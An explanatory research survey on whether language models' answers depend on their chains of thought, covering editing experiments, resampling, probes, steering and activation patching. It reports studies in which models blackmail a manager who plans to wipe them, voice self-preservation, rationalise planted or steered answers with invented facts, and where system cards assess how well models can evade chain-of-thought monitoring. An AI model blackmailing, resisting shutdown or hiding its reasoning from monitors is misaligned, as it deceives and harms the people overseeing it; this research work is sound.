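Accuracy is a blunt measure because it doesn't reflect which answer the altered text should lead to. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks where this is always clear. The model first writes an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, and a fixed rule turns it into an answer. Suppose a model grades an exam answer with a rubric of three items worth 3, 2 and 3 points. It marks the first two as true and gives 5 points. If someone changes the second item to false, the grade should become 3.

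Let $m_i$ be the structure that the model writes for question $i$, $y_i$ its answer, and $f$ the rule. The first measure is the share of the $N$ questions on which the answer is the one that the model's own structure implies:

$$F_{\mathrm{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(m_i) = y_i\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and "ID" stands for "in-distribution", meaning that nobody has interfered yet. The researchers then replace $m_i$ with an edited structure $m_i^\star$ and have the model answer again, which gives $y_i^\star$. If the model's structure was wrong they correct it, and if it was right they introduce an error. The second measure requires a match both times:

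$$F_{\mathrm{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(m_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ f(m_i^\star) = y_i^\star\big].$$

They tested 12 models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters, and switched off the reasoning mode of those that had one. The averages over all 12 were:

| Task | What the model writes first | Match before the edit ($F_{\mathrm{ID}}$) | Match after the edit | Match both times ($F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$) |
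|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem: grade a chemistry answer | a rubric of true-or-false items | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| AVeriTeC: check a factual claim | answers to yes-or-no sub-questions | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| TabFact: check a statement against a table | a database query | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| CRUXEval: predict a program's output | the variables' values, step by step | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

For AVeriTeC, Somov and colleagues give averages of about 0.72 and 0.49, which match their results without Qwen3-235B, the largest model. That model also had the largest drop of all, from an $F_{\mathrm{ID}}$ of 0.74 to an $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ of 0.16 on CRUXEval.

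Somov and colleagues treat the gap between the two measures as a sign that a model seems consistent but ignores edits. However, some gap is likely even in a model that relies on its text completely, because matching twice is harder than matching once. If such a model applies the rule correctly 72% of the time, and its errors before and after the edit are independent, its $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ will be $0.72 \times 0.72$, or about 0.52, which is close to the AVeriTeC average. On RiceChem, Qwen3-235B matched its structure on 83% of questions both before and after the edit, so the edits didn't lower the match rate. Its $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ was only 0.70, about what independent errors would produce.

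Comparing the match before the edit with the match after it is more informative. By that comparison, the match drops by an average of 15 points on AVeriTeC and improves on TabFact. The CRUXEval result still holds, since Qwen3-235B matched its own trace 74% of the time and the edited trace only 17% of the time.

The largest model rarely follows the edited trace, and Somov and colleagues suggest this is because a model that is good with code can work out the output directly from the program. The other Qwen models fit this explanation. From the smallest to the largest, the match before the edit rises from 0.26 to 0.74, while the match after it goes, unevenly, from 0.26 to 0.17. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes in both the trace and the output, so the two agree more often. This agreement can look like stronger evidence of faithfulness even if the program is the shared cause of both and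 the output doesn't depend on the trace.

Models could also reach the answer on AVeriTeC without writing a checklist, averaging 82% accuracy. On RiceChem, where they did poorly with or without the rubric, the best models had small gaps.

### Handing the rule to a tool

A model that fails to follow an edited structure may be ignoring it or bad at applying the rule. To remove the second possibility, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applies the rule. The model only had to pass the structure to the tool, and the tool's output counted as the answer. The gap then fell below 0.03 in most cases. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem, which had trouble passing the rubric to the tool correctly.

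Somov and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, much of the gap came from the difficulty of applying the rule. They also conclude that the larger Qwen models had been bypassing the trace on CRUXEval, since the tool closed off that shortcut. Both may be true, but the tool can't separate them, because with it the model no longer has to apply the rule and can no longer answer from the program. One could separate them by showing the model an edited structure without the original question. If the model applied the rule correctly there but not when it could see the question, it would be bypassing the structure.

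Either way, the tool gives users more control over the result, because the answer now has to come from the structure. A doctor who corrects an item on a checklist can be confident that the correction will be used to produce the answer, provided that the model passes it to the tool. But adding the tool doesn't make the checklists that the model wrote without it any more faithful.

Telling the models to follow the structure was much less effective. The strongest prompt was to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. With that prompt, Qwen3-8B's $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem, stayed at 0.30 on CRUXEval and fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC.

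Training the models to prefer answers that followed the edited structure worked better on some tasks. It raised Qwen3-8B's $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ to 0.73 on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, it raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its $F_{\mathrm{ID}}$ from 0.72 to 0.93, but its $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ went from 0.31 to 0.29. Measuring only agreement would have given the false impression that the model had come to rely on its checklist.

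### Edits can mislead in both directions

In all these experiments, a model may repair an edited explanation instead of following it. A program trace in which a variable has the wrong value looks like a mistake, and a good programmer would correct it. Somov and colleagues found that models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, so repair can't explain every failure to follow an edit. But that comparison is weakened because they could make corrections only where the model had got the structure wrong, and those were probably the harder questions.

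An edit can also come too late in the text to matter. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point in a chain of thought after which the model, if made to answer immediately, gives the same answer it would give at the end. On problems from a mathematics competition, changing numbers by up to 5 did the most damage before that point. Later steps had little or no effect on the answer, even when the model appeared to be rechecking its work. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses similar changes to separate "true-thinking" steps, which the answer depends on, from "decorative" ones. An answer can therefore depend on only some of the steps in a chain of thought. Bao and colleagues negated only the last third of the statements in a logic problem, so they could have missed an answer that depended on the first two thirds.

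An answer can change when someone else's text replaces the model's own, even if it depends little on what the model wrote. Inferring dependence from such a change is the opposite mistake. Suppose a model answers the planet question correctly 95% of the time with no chain of thought and 97% of the time with one. An experimenter replaces the chain of thought with a confident argument for Mercury, and the model answers B 80% of the time. The model usually followed the planted argument, even though its own chain of thought had raised its accuracy by only two percentage points.

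The test in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) has this limitation. The experimenters inserted hints into the reasoning of three models and compared how often an expected element appeared across 45,000 replies. They treat a change as support for the view that reasoning traces cause answers. A change does show that a trace can affect an answer, but the model might never have written the hint itself, so the hint's effect could be much larger than that of the model's ordinary reasoning. GPT-3.5's collapse on GSM8K may also overstate the effect of ordinary reasoning, although the model probably did need its own working on problems with several steps.

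### Letting the model write the text again

Researchers can have the model write its own explanation many times instead of planting text. The software draws tokens at random, so 100 runs on the same prompt will usually produce 100 different explanations. But the model's internal state before the first word of the explanation depends only on the prompt, so that state, including any commitment to an answer, is the same in every run. An earlier commitment therefore can't explain why some explanations lead to B and others to D.

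The same argument can be put as an equation. Let $x$ be the prompt and $E$ everything the model writes between the prompt and the answer. Then

$$P(A = a \mid do(E = e),\, x) = P(A = a \mid E = e,\, x).$$

Counting runs gives an estimate of the right side. A shared cause would normally make the two sides differ, but here they are equal because the prompt is held constant. Explanations then differ only because of the random draws, and those draws can affect the answer only through the text.

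Suppose the planet prompt includes the expert's choice of Mercury and we run the model 100 times. The explanation supports Mercury in 60 runs, and the model answers B in 57 of those (95%). The explanation supports Venus in the other 40, and the model answers B in 4 of those (10%). The expert's choice was in the prompt every time, so it can't account for the difference between those rates, though it may be why as many as 60 explanations supported Mercury. If a commitment alone had produced the agreement, as in the earlier 82% example, the rate of B would have been the same after both kinds of explanation.

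Resampling also has limits, because the answer may depend on only one early word of the explanation. A first word like "Mercury" can influence both the rest of the explanation and the answer. Short openings do matter in practice. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that starting a model's reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright" led to much longer reasoning with more checking, and to better results on mathematics benchmarks. To test whether the later text matters, one can keep the opening and resample only what follows.

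The test also can't show whether the answer depends on the explanation if the answer never varies. If all 100 runs end in B, the explanations may have no effect, or every explanation may have supported B. The runs show only that other answers are rare, probably under 3% of runs. We would expect this result from a model strongly committed to one answer, which is the case that worries people most.

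### What resampling has found

The most extensive study is by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*. They resampled from successive points in a chain of thought, which gives an effect for each sentence $s_i$:

$$P(A \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_i) - P(A \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}).$$

This removes the most trivial kind of agreement. When a model screening job applicants wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it answered no 99% of the time. But that sentence had very little effect on the answer, because the earlier text had already settled it.

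In one experiment, four reasoning models played an email assistant that learns that a manager plans to wipe it and is having an affair. For each model, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and resampled each sentence 100 times. Sentences that laid out a plan affected what the models did more than sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which had almost no effect.

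The experiment shows that writing the sentence made little difference, but it doesn't rule out a survival motive. If the prompt had already produced such a motive inside the model, the motive would have been present in every run, and resampling couldn't have detected it. Macar and colleagues likewise say that their result isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation.

Resampled text often repeats the idea that the researchers are trying to remove. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore counts only replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence. Macar and colleagues go further and resample until the idea is also absent from the rest of the text. This prevents the model from restoring a deleted step, but it selects runs by what happens later. A run in which no plan for blackmail ever appears was very likely heading toward a different outcome anyway, so part of the measured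 effect of planning sentences may come from this selection.

The study also gives a reason to distrust handwritten edits. To discourage blackmail, the researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences with the same meaning that were sampled from the model itself at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. Yet the text just after the insertion showed a change of plan about equally often, after 67% of the resampled sentences and 65% of the handwritten ones. The models seem to have reacted to the handwritten sentences and then returned to their original plan. If other models do this too, many editing experiments have underestimated how much answers depend on the text.

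Macar and colleagues also tested whether a chain of thought can carry the influence of a cue it doesn't mention. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied its first few sentences into a prompt with no hint, had the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with more and more of the text.

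The more text Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning", as opposed to a justification for an answer the model had already chosen. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

This is good evidence that an answer can depend on a chain of thought that leaves out what influenced it, but weaker evidence about how much of the hint's influence went through the text. The researchers had picked chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer, and copying more of any such chain would probably make that answer more likely, even if the chain had been written without the professor's hint. Comparing these chains with ones that reached the same answer without a hint would help.

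A further experiment shows why the prompt has to stay the same. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in names suggesting a different ethnicity and gender. The sentences in its chain of thought accounted for an estimated 77.5% of the difference between its decisions for Black women and White men. But changing the name changes the prompt, and therefore the model's state before the explanation. That state could have influenced both the sentences and the decision, a possibility that resampling guards against by keeping the prompt fixed. The researchers also used only eight prompts on which the model's decisions varied, with an average of 46% in favour of an interview, so the results apply to close calls.

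### What developers report about current models

Recent system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model before release, focus less on whether answers depend on the reasoning than on whether people can use the reasoning to monitor the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, has a section on "chain-of-thought controllability" but no section named for faithfulness. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The card for the 5.2 models, reviewed section by section in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also covers controllability.

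A model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning is indirect evidence about whether its answer depends on that reasoning. If a model can leave out a step when asked and still solve the problem, its answer didn't need that step in the text. But the model may still rely on its written steps when it isn't asked to leave any out.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also from September 2026, raises a similar concern. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card on a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's safety overview says the findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would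 make sense if a model has to write out its steps to solve harder problems, because its answers would then depend on what it wrote.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also tracks passages where the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Counting these passages doesn't show whether they change what the model does. They could have as little effect as the sentences about self-preservation, and resampling them would be one way to test this.

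## Is the answer already fixed before the explanation begins?

When a model gives the same answer every time, resampling can't show whether that answer was fixed before the explanation began. Researchers have therefore checked the model's internal activity just before the explanation starts for signs that the answer is already fixed.

### Reading the answer early

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers can use at that token and at later ones. A linear probe predicts something, such as whether the model will answer yes, from a weighted sum of these numbers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that probes test whether information is present, not whether the model uses it.

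In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, researchers trained probes on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks, and each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the final colon. They averaged them separately for the training questions that the model went on to answer yes and no, and took the difference:

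$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

They then scored each new question by how closely the model's activations pointed in the direction $w$. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a random question the model will answer yes scores higher than a random one it will answer no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The order of the options was random, so a preference for the letter A couldn't produce a high AUC.

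They also tested whether the models needed their chains of thought. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, or with a slightly altered version that implied the wrong answer. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Task | AUC before the explanation | Average accuracy gain from a chain of thought | Answers flipped by an ellipsis | Answers flipped by a wrong chain of thought |
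|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 0.99–1.00 | none | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The ellipsis flipped at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The researchers take this as direct evidence that most answers don't depend on the chain of thought. It shows that the models could usually reach the same answer without the text, but not that they had the answer before the text would have begun. A model can also work out the answer after the ellipsis. Results on the logical deduction task suggest that this happens, because few answers flipped even though the probes were weak. But the probes may have missed an answer that the model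 stored in some other form. The researchers also used only questions that the model had got right, so they probably selected many that were easy to answer without written reasoning.

The last column is more relevant to whether the answer is fixed. On anachronisms, the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly, yet inserting a wrong chain of thought reversed more than half of the answers in every model. Inserted text may influence the model more than its own text does, but an answer that a few altered words can reverse was not final, so the probes on this task are better described as detecting a strong leaning.

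### Pushing the answer

A probe's direction might predict the answer without affecting it. Activation steering tests this by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w.$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push. In the same study, the researchers pushed correct answers towards the opposite answer and compared this with equally strong pushes in random directions at right angles to $w$. Pushing along $w$ always flipped more answers. The random pushes also flipped many, often levelling off at around 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The contrast was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes disturbed them less.

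The steered explanations often went wrong in one of two ways. Some supported the new answer with false premises. For example, a steered model's response to a sports question included the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow. When asked whether it was plausible that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, one model correctly repeated that they were the cheapest, then answered that the statement was implausible.

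The researchers argue that invented premises show the model's ability to reason is intact, since it has to pick falsehoods that fit the answer. They also argue that when the conclusion doesn't follow, the answer can't have come from the written reasoning. But in a sample of 200 explanations, a language model classified 108 as having both faults, 47 as having only false premises, and 40 as having only a conclusion that didn't follow. Explanations with both faults became more common as the push grew stronger, so some of the flips probably came from general damage. The invented premises are also consistent with the push changing the text and the text then changing the answer.

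A more basic problem is that the push acts on every token after the prompt, including the answer itself. It therefore creates a shared cause:

$$E \leftarrow \text{push} \rightarrow A.$$

This shows what explanations can look like when something outside the text forces the answer, but not that the model's own state at the colon normally works this way. The researchers acknowledge that the push may have directly biased the final token, and leave open whether they altered a commitment. Stopping the push before the answer would remove that direct route. Pushing only at the colon would come closer to testing what the early state does by itself.

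### Deciding whether to use a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for early decisions in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models received a request and a list of tools, such as a weather lookup, and had to decide whether to call one. Before the first token of reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUC dipped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end.

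The probes made the same prediction before and after the reasoning over 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the early probe was wrong or the reasoning changed the decision.

The probes may also have detected a reason for the decision instead of the decision itself. In BFCL, one of the benchmarks, the no-call cases are requests that none of the listed tools can handle, so a probe could do well by detecting that mismatch. If the mismatch caused the model not to call a tool, a model that wrote "none of these tools can play music" would be giving the actual reason for its decision, even though a probe could predict that decision before the model wrote anything. Similarly, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* suggests that its probes detect general concepts, such as "impossible", that determine the answer in context.

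Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models, with these results at the strongest setting:

| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance. But the steering again continued while the model wrote its reasoning and made its decision, so this experiment has the same limitation as the earlier one.

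When steering induced a tool call, the model's reasoning often justified it. Asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it set the volume to 100. Two language models classified how the steered responses differed from the normal ones. Their classifications agreed for 58 of Qwen3-4B's 62 induced calls on When2Call, and in 53 of those 58 they found invented facts, settings or user intentions.

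When a tool call was prevented, the reasoning looked less like smooth rationalisation. The most common change in Qwen3-4B's reasoning on When2Call was more hedging. In one case, the model reasoned at length about whether "Pleasanton" was a complete location, then asked the user for the state instead of searching for a hair salon.

Steering also worked better when Qwen3-4B reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the same steering induced 29% of calls on When2Call instead of 62%. If the reasoning only justified a decision the model had already made, switching it off should have made little difference. Some of the steering effect therefore probably came through the reasoning text, though a longer response also gives steering more tokens to act on.

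### When reasoning overturns a leaning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a case where an answer that looked settled later changed. They asked DeepSeek-R1 what a certain line of code prints in Python 3. Early in the reasoning, a probe favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

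Other answers seem settled from the start. In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU, a set of exam questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer was at least 90% from start to finish. Per step, the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation less than half as often in these responses as in the others. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues without revealing an answer the model already strongly favours. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved as the model reasoned.

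A cue can also make a model lean toward an answer before it writes an explanation. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to predict whether three models would switch to an option suggested by a hint. They used only responses that didn't mention the hint. Before the models began reasoning, the probes predicted the switch about as well as a language model that read the full chain of thought. In the planet example, a probe like this might predict the switch to B before the model writes anything about Mercury. But the probe might be detecting only that the model is unsure, and so more likely to be swayed by a hint, not that it has already committed to B.

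### Why the task matters

A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes its first token. Writing out steps lets it do more, because it can store intermediate results in the text and build on them. If a problem needs more steps than the model can complete internally, it can't have worked out the answer before the explanation begins, so an early commitment to an answer can't explain why a correct answer matches a correct chain of thought.

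Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found a task that behaves this way. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of a set of artificial puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning. Before the reasoning began, their probe identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for guessing, and it was still near chance halfway through. Larger probes memorised the training examples but did no better on new ones. Han and colleagues caution that the answer could be present in a form their probes can't read.

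Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, compared tasks without probes. They interrupted the model before it started reasoning and after each sentence of reasoning, and made it answer immediately. For four Qwen3 models, the answer stayed the same throughout in 96–99% of tool-choice cases but only 18–31% of mathematics problems. This helps explain why Esakkiraja and colleagues found such predictable decisions, since choices about tools may seldom need much reasoning.

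Datta and colleagues describe the text a model writes after it last changes its answer as possible "post-decision explanation". But we can identify the last change only in hindsight. If the model checks its answer and finds no mistake, the answer stays the same, though finding a mistake might have changed it.

Early probe readings are also ambiguous, because a probe may detect what the model is about to write instead of its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate in a puzzle, Han and colleagues could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, however, the final answer was easier to read than the next option mentioned. The ambiguity could still affect probes placed before an explanation, especially a short one that opens with the answer.

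*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* also includes one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes were considerably weaker than in the other five models on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC exceeded 0.9. Steering flipped a negligible share of answers compared with the random pushes, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models rely more on their chains of thought because training rewards those that lead to correct answers. If so, a probe can easily detect an early leaning that has little influence on the final answer.

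The steering method may also explain the weak result. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique. Steering did change many decisions in their two other reasoning models. The weak result therefore doesn't establish that reasoning models in general lack early commitments.

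### Does the explanation add anything to the commitment score?

These studies relate the early state to the answer, but they don't directly test whether the explanation predicts anything more. To find out, one could group questions by the probe's score $S$ before the explanation, then compare explanations that argue for different answers. Let $E$ be 1 if the explanation argues for yes and 0 if it argues for no, and let $A$ be 1 if the model answers yes. For each score $s$, calculate

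$$\Delta(s) = P(A=1 \mid S=s, E=1) - P(A=1 \mid S=s, E=0).$$

If the commitment produces all the agreement and the score fully captures the commitment, this difference should be about zero. A clear difference would mean the explanation contains information about the answer that the score doesn't.

Whoever judges what an explanation argues for must not see its conclusion, or the test would count the answer twice. The commitment score must also come from before the explanation. Even then, a difference above zero wouldn't prove that the text caused the answer, because errors in the probe can also produce a difference. Resampling the explanation for each prompt would avoid this problem. Researchers could then measure how much each prompt's answer depends on the text, and whether this dependence shrinks as the commitment score becomes more extreme.

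The sports questions, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.96, look like a better place to start than anachronisms or logical deduction. On anachronisms, the explanations probably almost always support the answer that the score predicts, which leaves few cases to compare. Logical deduction should have more of these cases, but the score is too weak there to account for much of the agreement.

Nobody seems to have published this analysis with a probe's score. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* addresses a related question with mediation analysis, which splits a hint's effect on the answer into the part that passes through the chain of thought and the part that doesn't. But it compares prompts with and without a hint, whereas this analysis would compare explanations that follow equally strong commitments.

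Wan, Jia and Li (2025) come closest to testing this in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave each option when answering directly, rather than with a probe, and grouped questions by that confidence. When Mistral 7B was confident on commonsense questions, its explanations more often supported its original choice. Within each group, they then examined how features of the explanation, such as its relevance, related to how much it helped the model predict the answer. The relationship was stronger when the model was less confident.

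They also gave each model explanations, written by another model, for answers it didn't favour. On commonsense questions, OLMo 2 7B followed Mistral 7B's explanation 50% of the time when it was highly confident in its own answer, 64% when it was moderately confident and 78% when it wasn't very confident. When Mistral 7B was given OLMo 2 7B's explanations, the figures were 51%, 72% and 83%. Confidence made the models harder to persuade, but even when highly confident they followed the contrary explanation about half the time. As with other planted texts, these figures may overstate how much a model's own explanations influence its answers.

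## When the explanation comes after the answer, does it draw on what decided the answer?

A model that explains its answer afterwards can read that answer while writing the explanation. To see how much the model relies on the answer it reads, researchers can replace it with one the model didn't give and ask the model to explain why it gave that answer.

### Defending someone else's answer

Psychologists tested this on people first. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenters sometimes showed participants the chosen face again and asked them to explain their choice, but on some of those trials they had secretly switched the two photographs. Participants reported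 only 13% of the switches and otherwise mostly gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, but the name may be too strong, because *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence, partly from pupil size, that people detect some switches without saying so.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with 50 people who compared chatbot replies. Each participant picked the better reply in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected reply as the participant's choice and asked for a justification. Wu then sorted the 200 justifications by which reply they drew on:

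| Justification | Share |
|---|---|
| Objects that this is not the chosen reply | 9% |
| Draws on the reply the participant really chose | 34.5% |
| Draws on the reply shown instead | 21% |
| Too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Wu stresses that 91% of the swaps went unreported. But when people didn't object, 69 of the 111 justifications specific enough to trace drew on the reply they had originally chosen. So a person's explanation can draw on the original choice even after someone has switched it. Language models sorted the justifications, and Wu then checked the sorting by hand. However, a person can remember a reply without remembering why they preferred it.

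Wu also tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose a reply and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted at most 1.5% of these swaps, and the other six accepted between 4% and 33%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". It then praised the same reply as "focused, clear, and relevant" after being told that it had preferred A.

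The nine models may have resisted the swaps by rereading their first reply, which was still in the conversation, rather than through self-knowledge. When Wu had the models begin with a letter and no reasons, four accepted significantly more swaps. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every swap, but they too could see the letter they had given. Some models may also have noticed a swap and gone along with it. When Wu credited models with the right choice but urged them to reconsider, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time.

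Suppose a model writes a supporting explanation 98% of the time, whether it gave the answer or was only told that it had. The likelihood ratio is then $0.98/0.98 = 1$, so the fact that an explanation supports the answer is no evidence about whether it has any connection with a decision. A model that had answered D to the planet question, and was then told it had answered B, would write the sentence about Mercury and the Sun just as readily.

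This doesn't show that the model invents the reasons for its own answers. A barrister who can argue either side of a case may still tell a friend truthfully which side she believes, and why. How far an explanation draws on what decided the answer may also vary from question to question. Wu's models accepted more swaps when their first preference was weak, although Wu measured weakness only by whether the model had disagreed with human raters. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021) reports something similar for people.

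### Copying activity from one run to another

Researchers can test whether an explanation draws on more than the answer by changing the model's internal activity while it explains. The usual method, activation patching, needs two prompts. In the planet example, an expert might choose B in one prompt and C in the other.

1. Run the model on the first prompt, the source, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt, the target, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones.
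3. Let the run continue, and measure how far the output has moved towards the source's output.

If $\ell$ is the model's score for some output, the movement is

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}.$$

Suppose the score is 5 in the source run and 1 in the target run. If the patch raises the target's score to 3, the result is 0.5, so the copied activity accounted for half of the difference between the runs.

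In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria used patching to score faithfulness by whether the same places in the network matter for the answer and for the explanation. They made their pairs of prompts by replacing words. As we saw, one commitment could produce both the answer's pattern of important places and the explanation's. The patterns could also match because some parts of the network matter for nearly everything the model writes.

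### Three kinds of evidence and their controls

Eftekharizadeh designed controls for problems of this second kind. In the experiment described earlier, an expert's choice often changed the answers of three models, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. The choice might still have influenced those explanations. To find out, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer the same, changed which option the expert named, and looked for three kinds of internal evidence:

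| Evidence | Other possible reason for it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | They matter for producing any fluent text | Random components of the same kind, from the same layers |
| Copying activity from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activity would change it | Activity from a run in which the expert named another option |
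| A direction in the activations reveals which option the expert named, and editing it changes the explanation | Any direction found in the same way would change it | A direction fitted after scrambling the labels |

In the search for components, the top 24 carried 2.42 times as much of the effect as random ones on one set of questions. On a separate set they carried 1.85 times as much, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had fixed in advance. The effect was also too small compared with its variation from question to question.

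For the copying test, Eftekharizadeh measured movement as a share of the change that really altering the expert's choice would cause. Copying from a run with the same expert's choice moved the explanation by 0.194, which looks substantial. Copying from a run in which the expert named the other option moved it by 0.189. One can split these figures into a generic part $g$, which any copied activity would produce, and a part $s$ that depends on the expert's choice:

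$$g = \frac{0.194 + 0.189}{2} \approx 0.192, \qquad s = \frac{0.189 - 0.194}{2} \approx -0.003.$$

Nearly all the movement was generic. Eftekharizadeh traced it to an alignment mistake that had put activity from the expert's sentence onto unrelated words. With the alignment corrected, $s$ was $-0.0009$ (interval $-0.020$ to $0.011$), so there could still be a small real effect.

### Scrambled labels

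The third test produced the strongest result. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that captured how the model's activations differed when the expert named one option instead of another. On new questions, these directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in those differences. The next step was to erase the direction $v$ from the model's state $h$ at the last token before the answer:

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, v \rangle v.$$

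This removes the part of the state along $v$ and leaves the rest. Eftekharizadeh then looked at the probabilities for the first word of the explanation.

In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction moved those probabilities by 0.28% as much as altering the expert's choice would. This effect was tiny but statistically clear, and random directions typical of the model's activity didn't reproduce it. Eftekharizadeh also refitted the directions after scrambling the record of which option the expert had named in each training question. Erasing these scrambled directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with edits of about the same size. The result therefore failed the rule fixed in advance, which required this share to be clearly below 50%.

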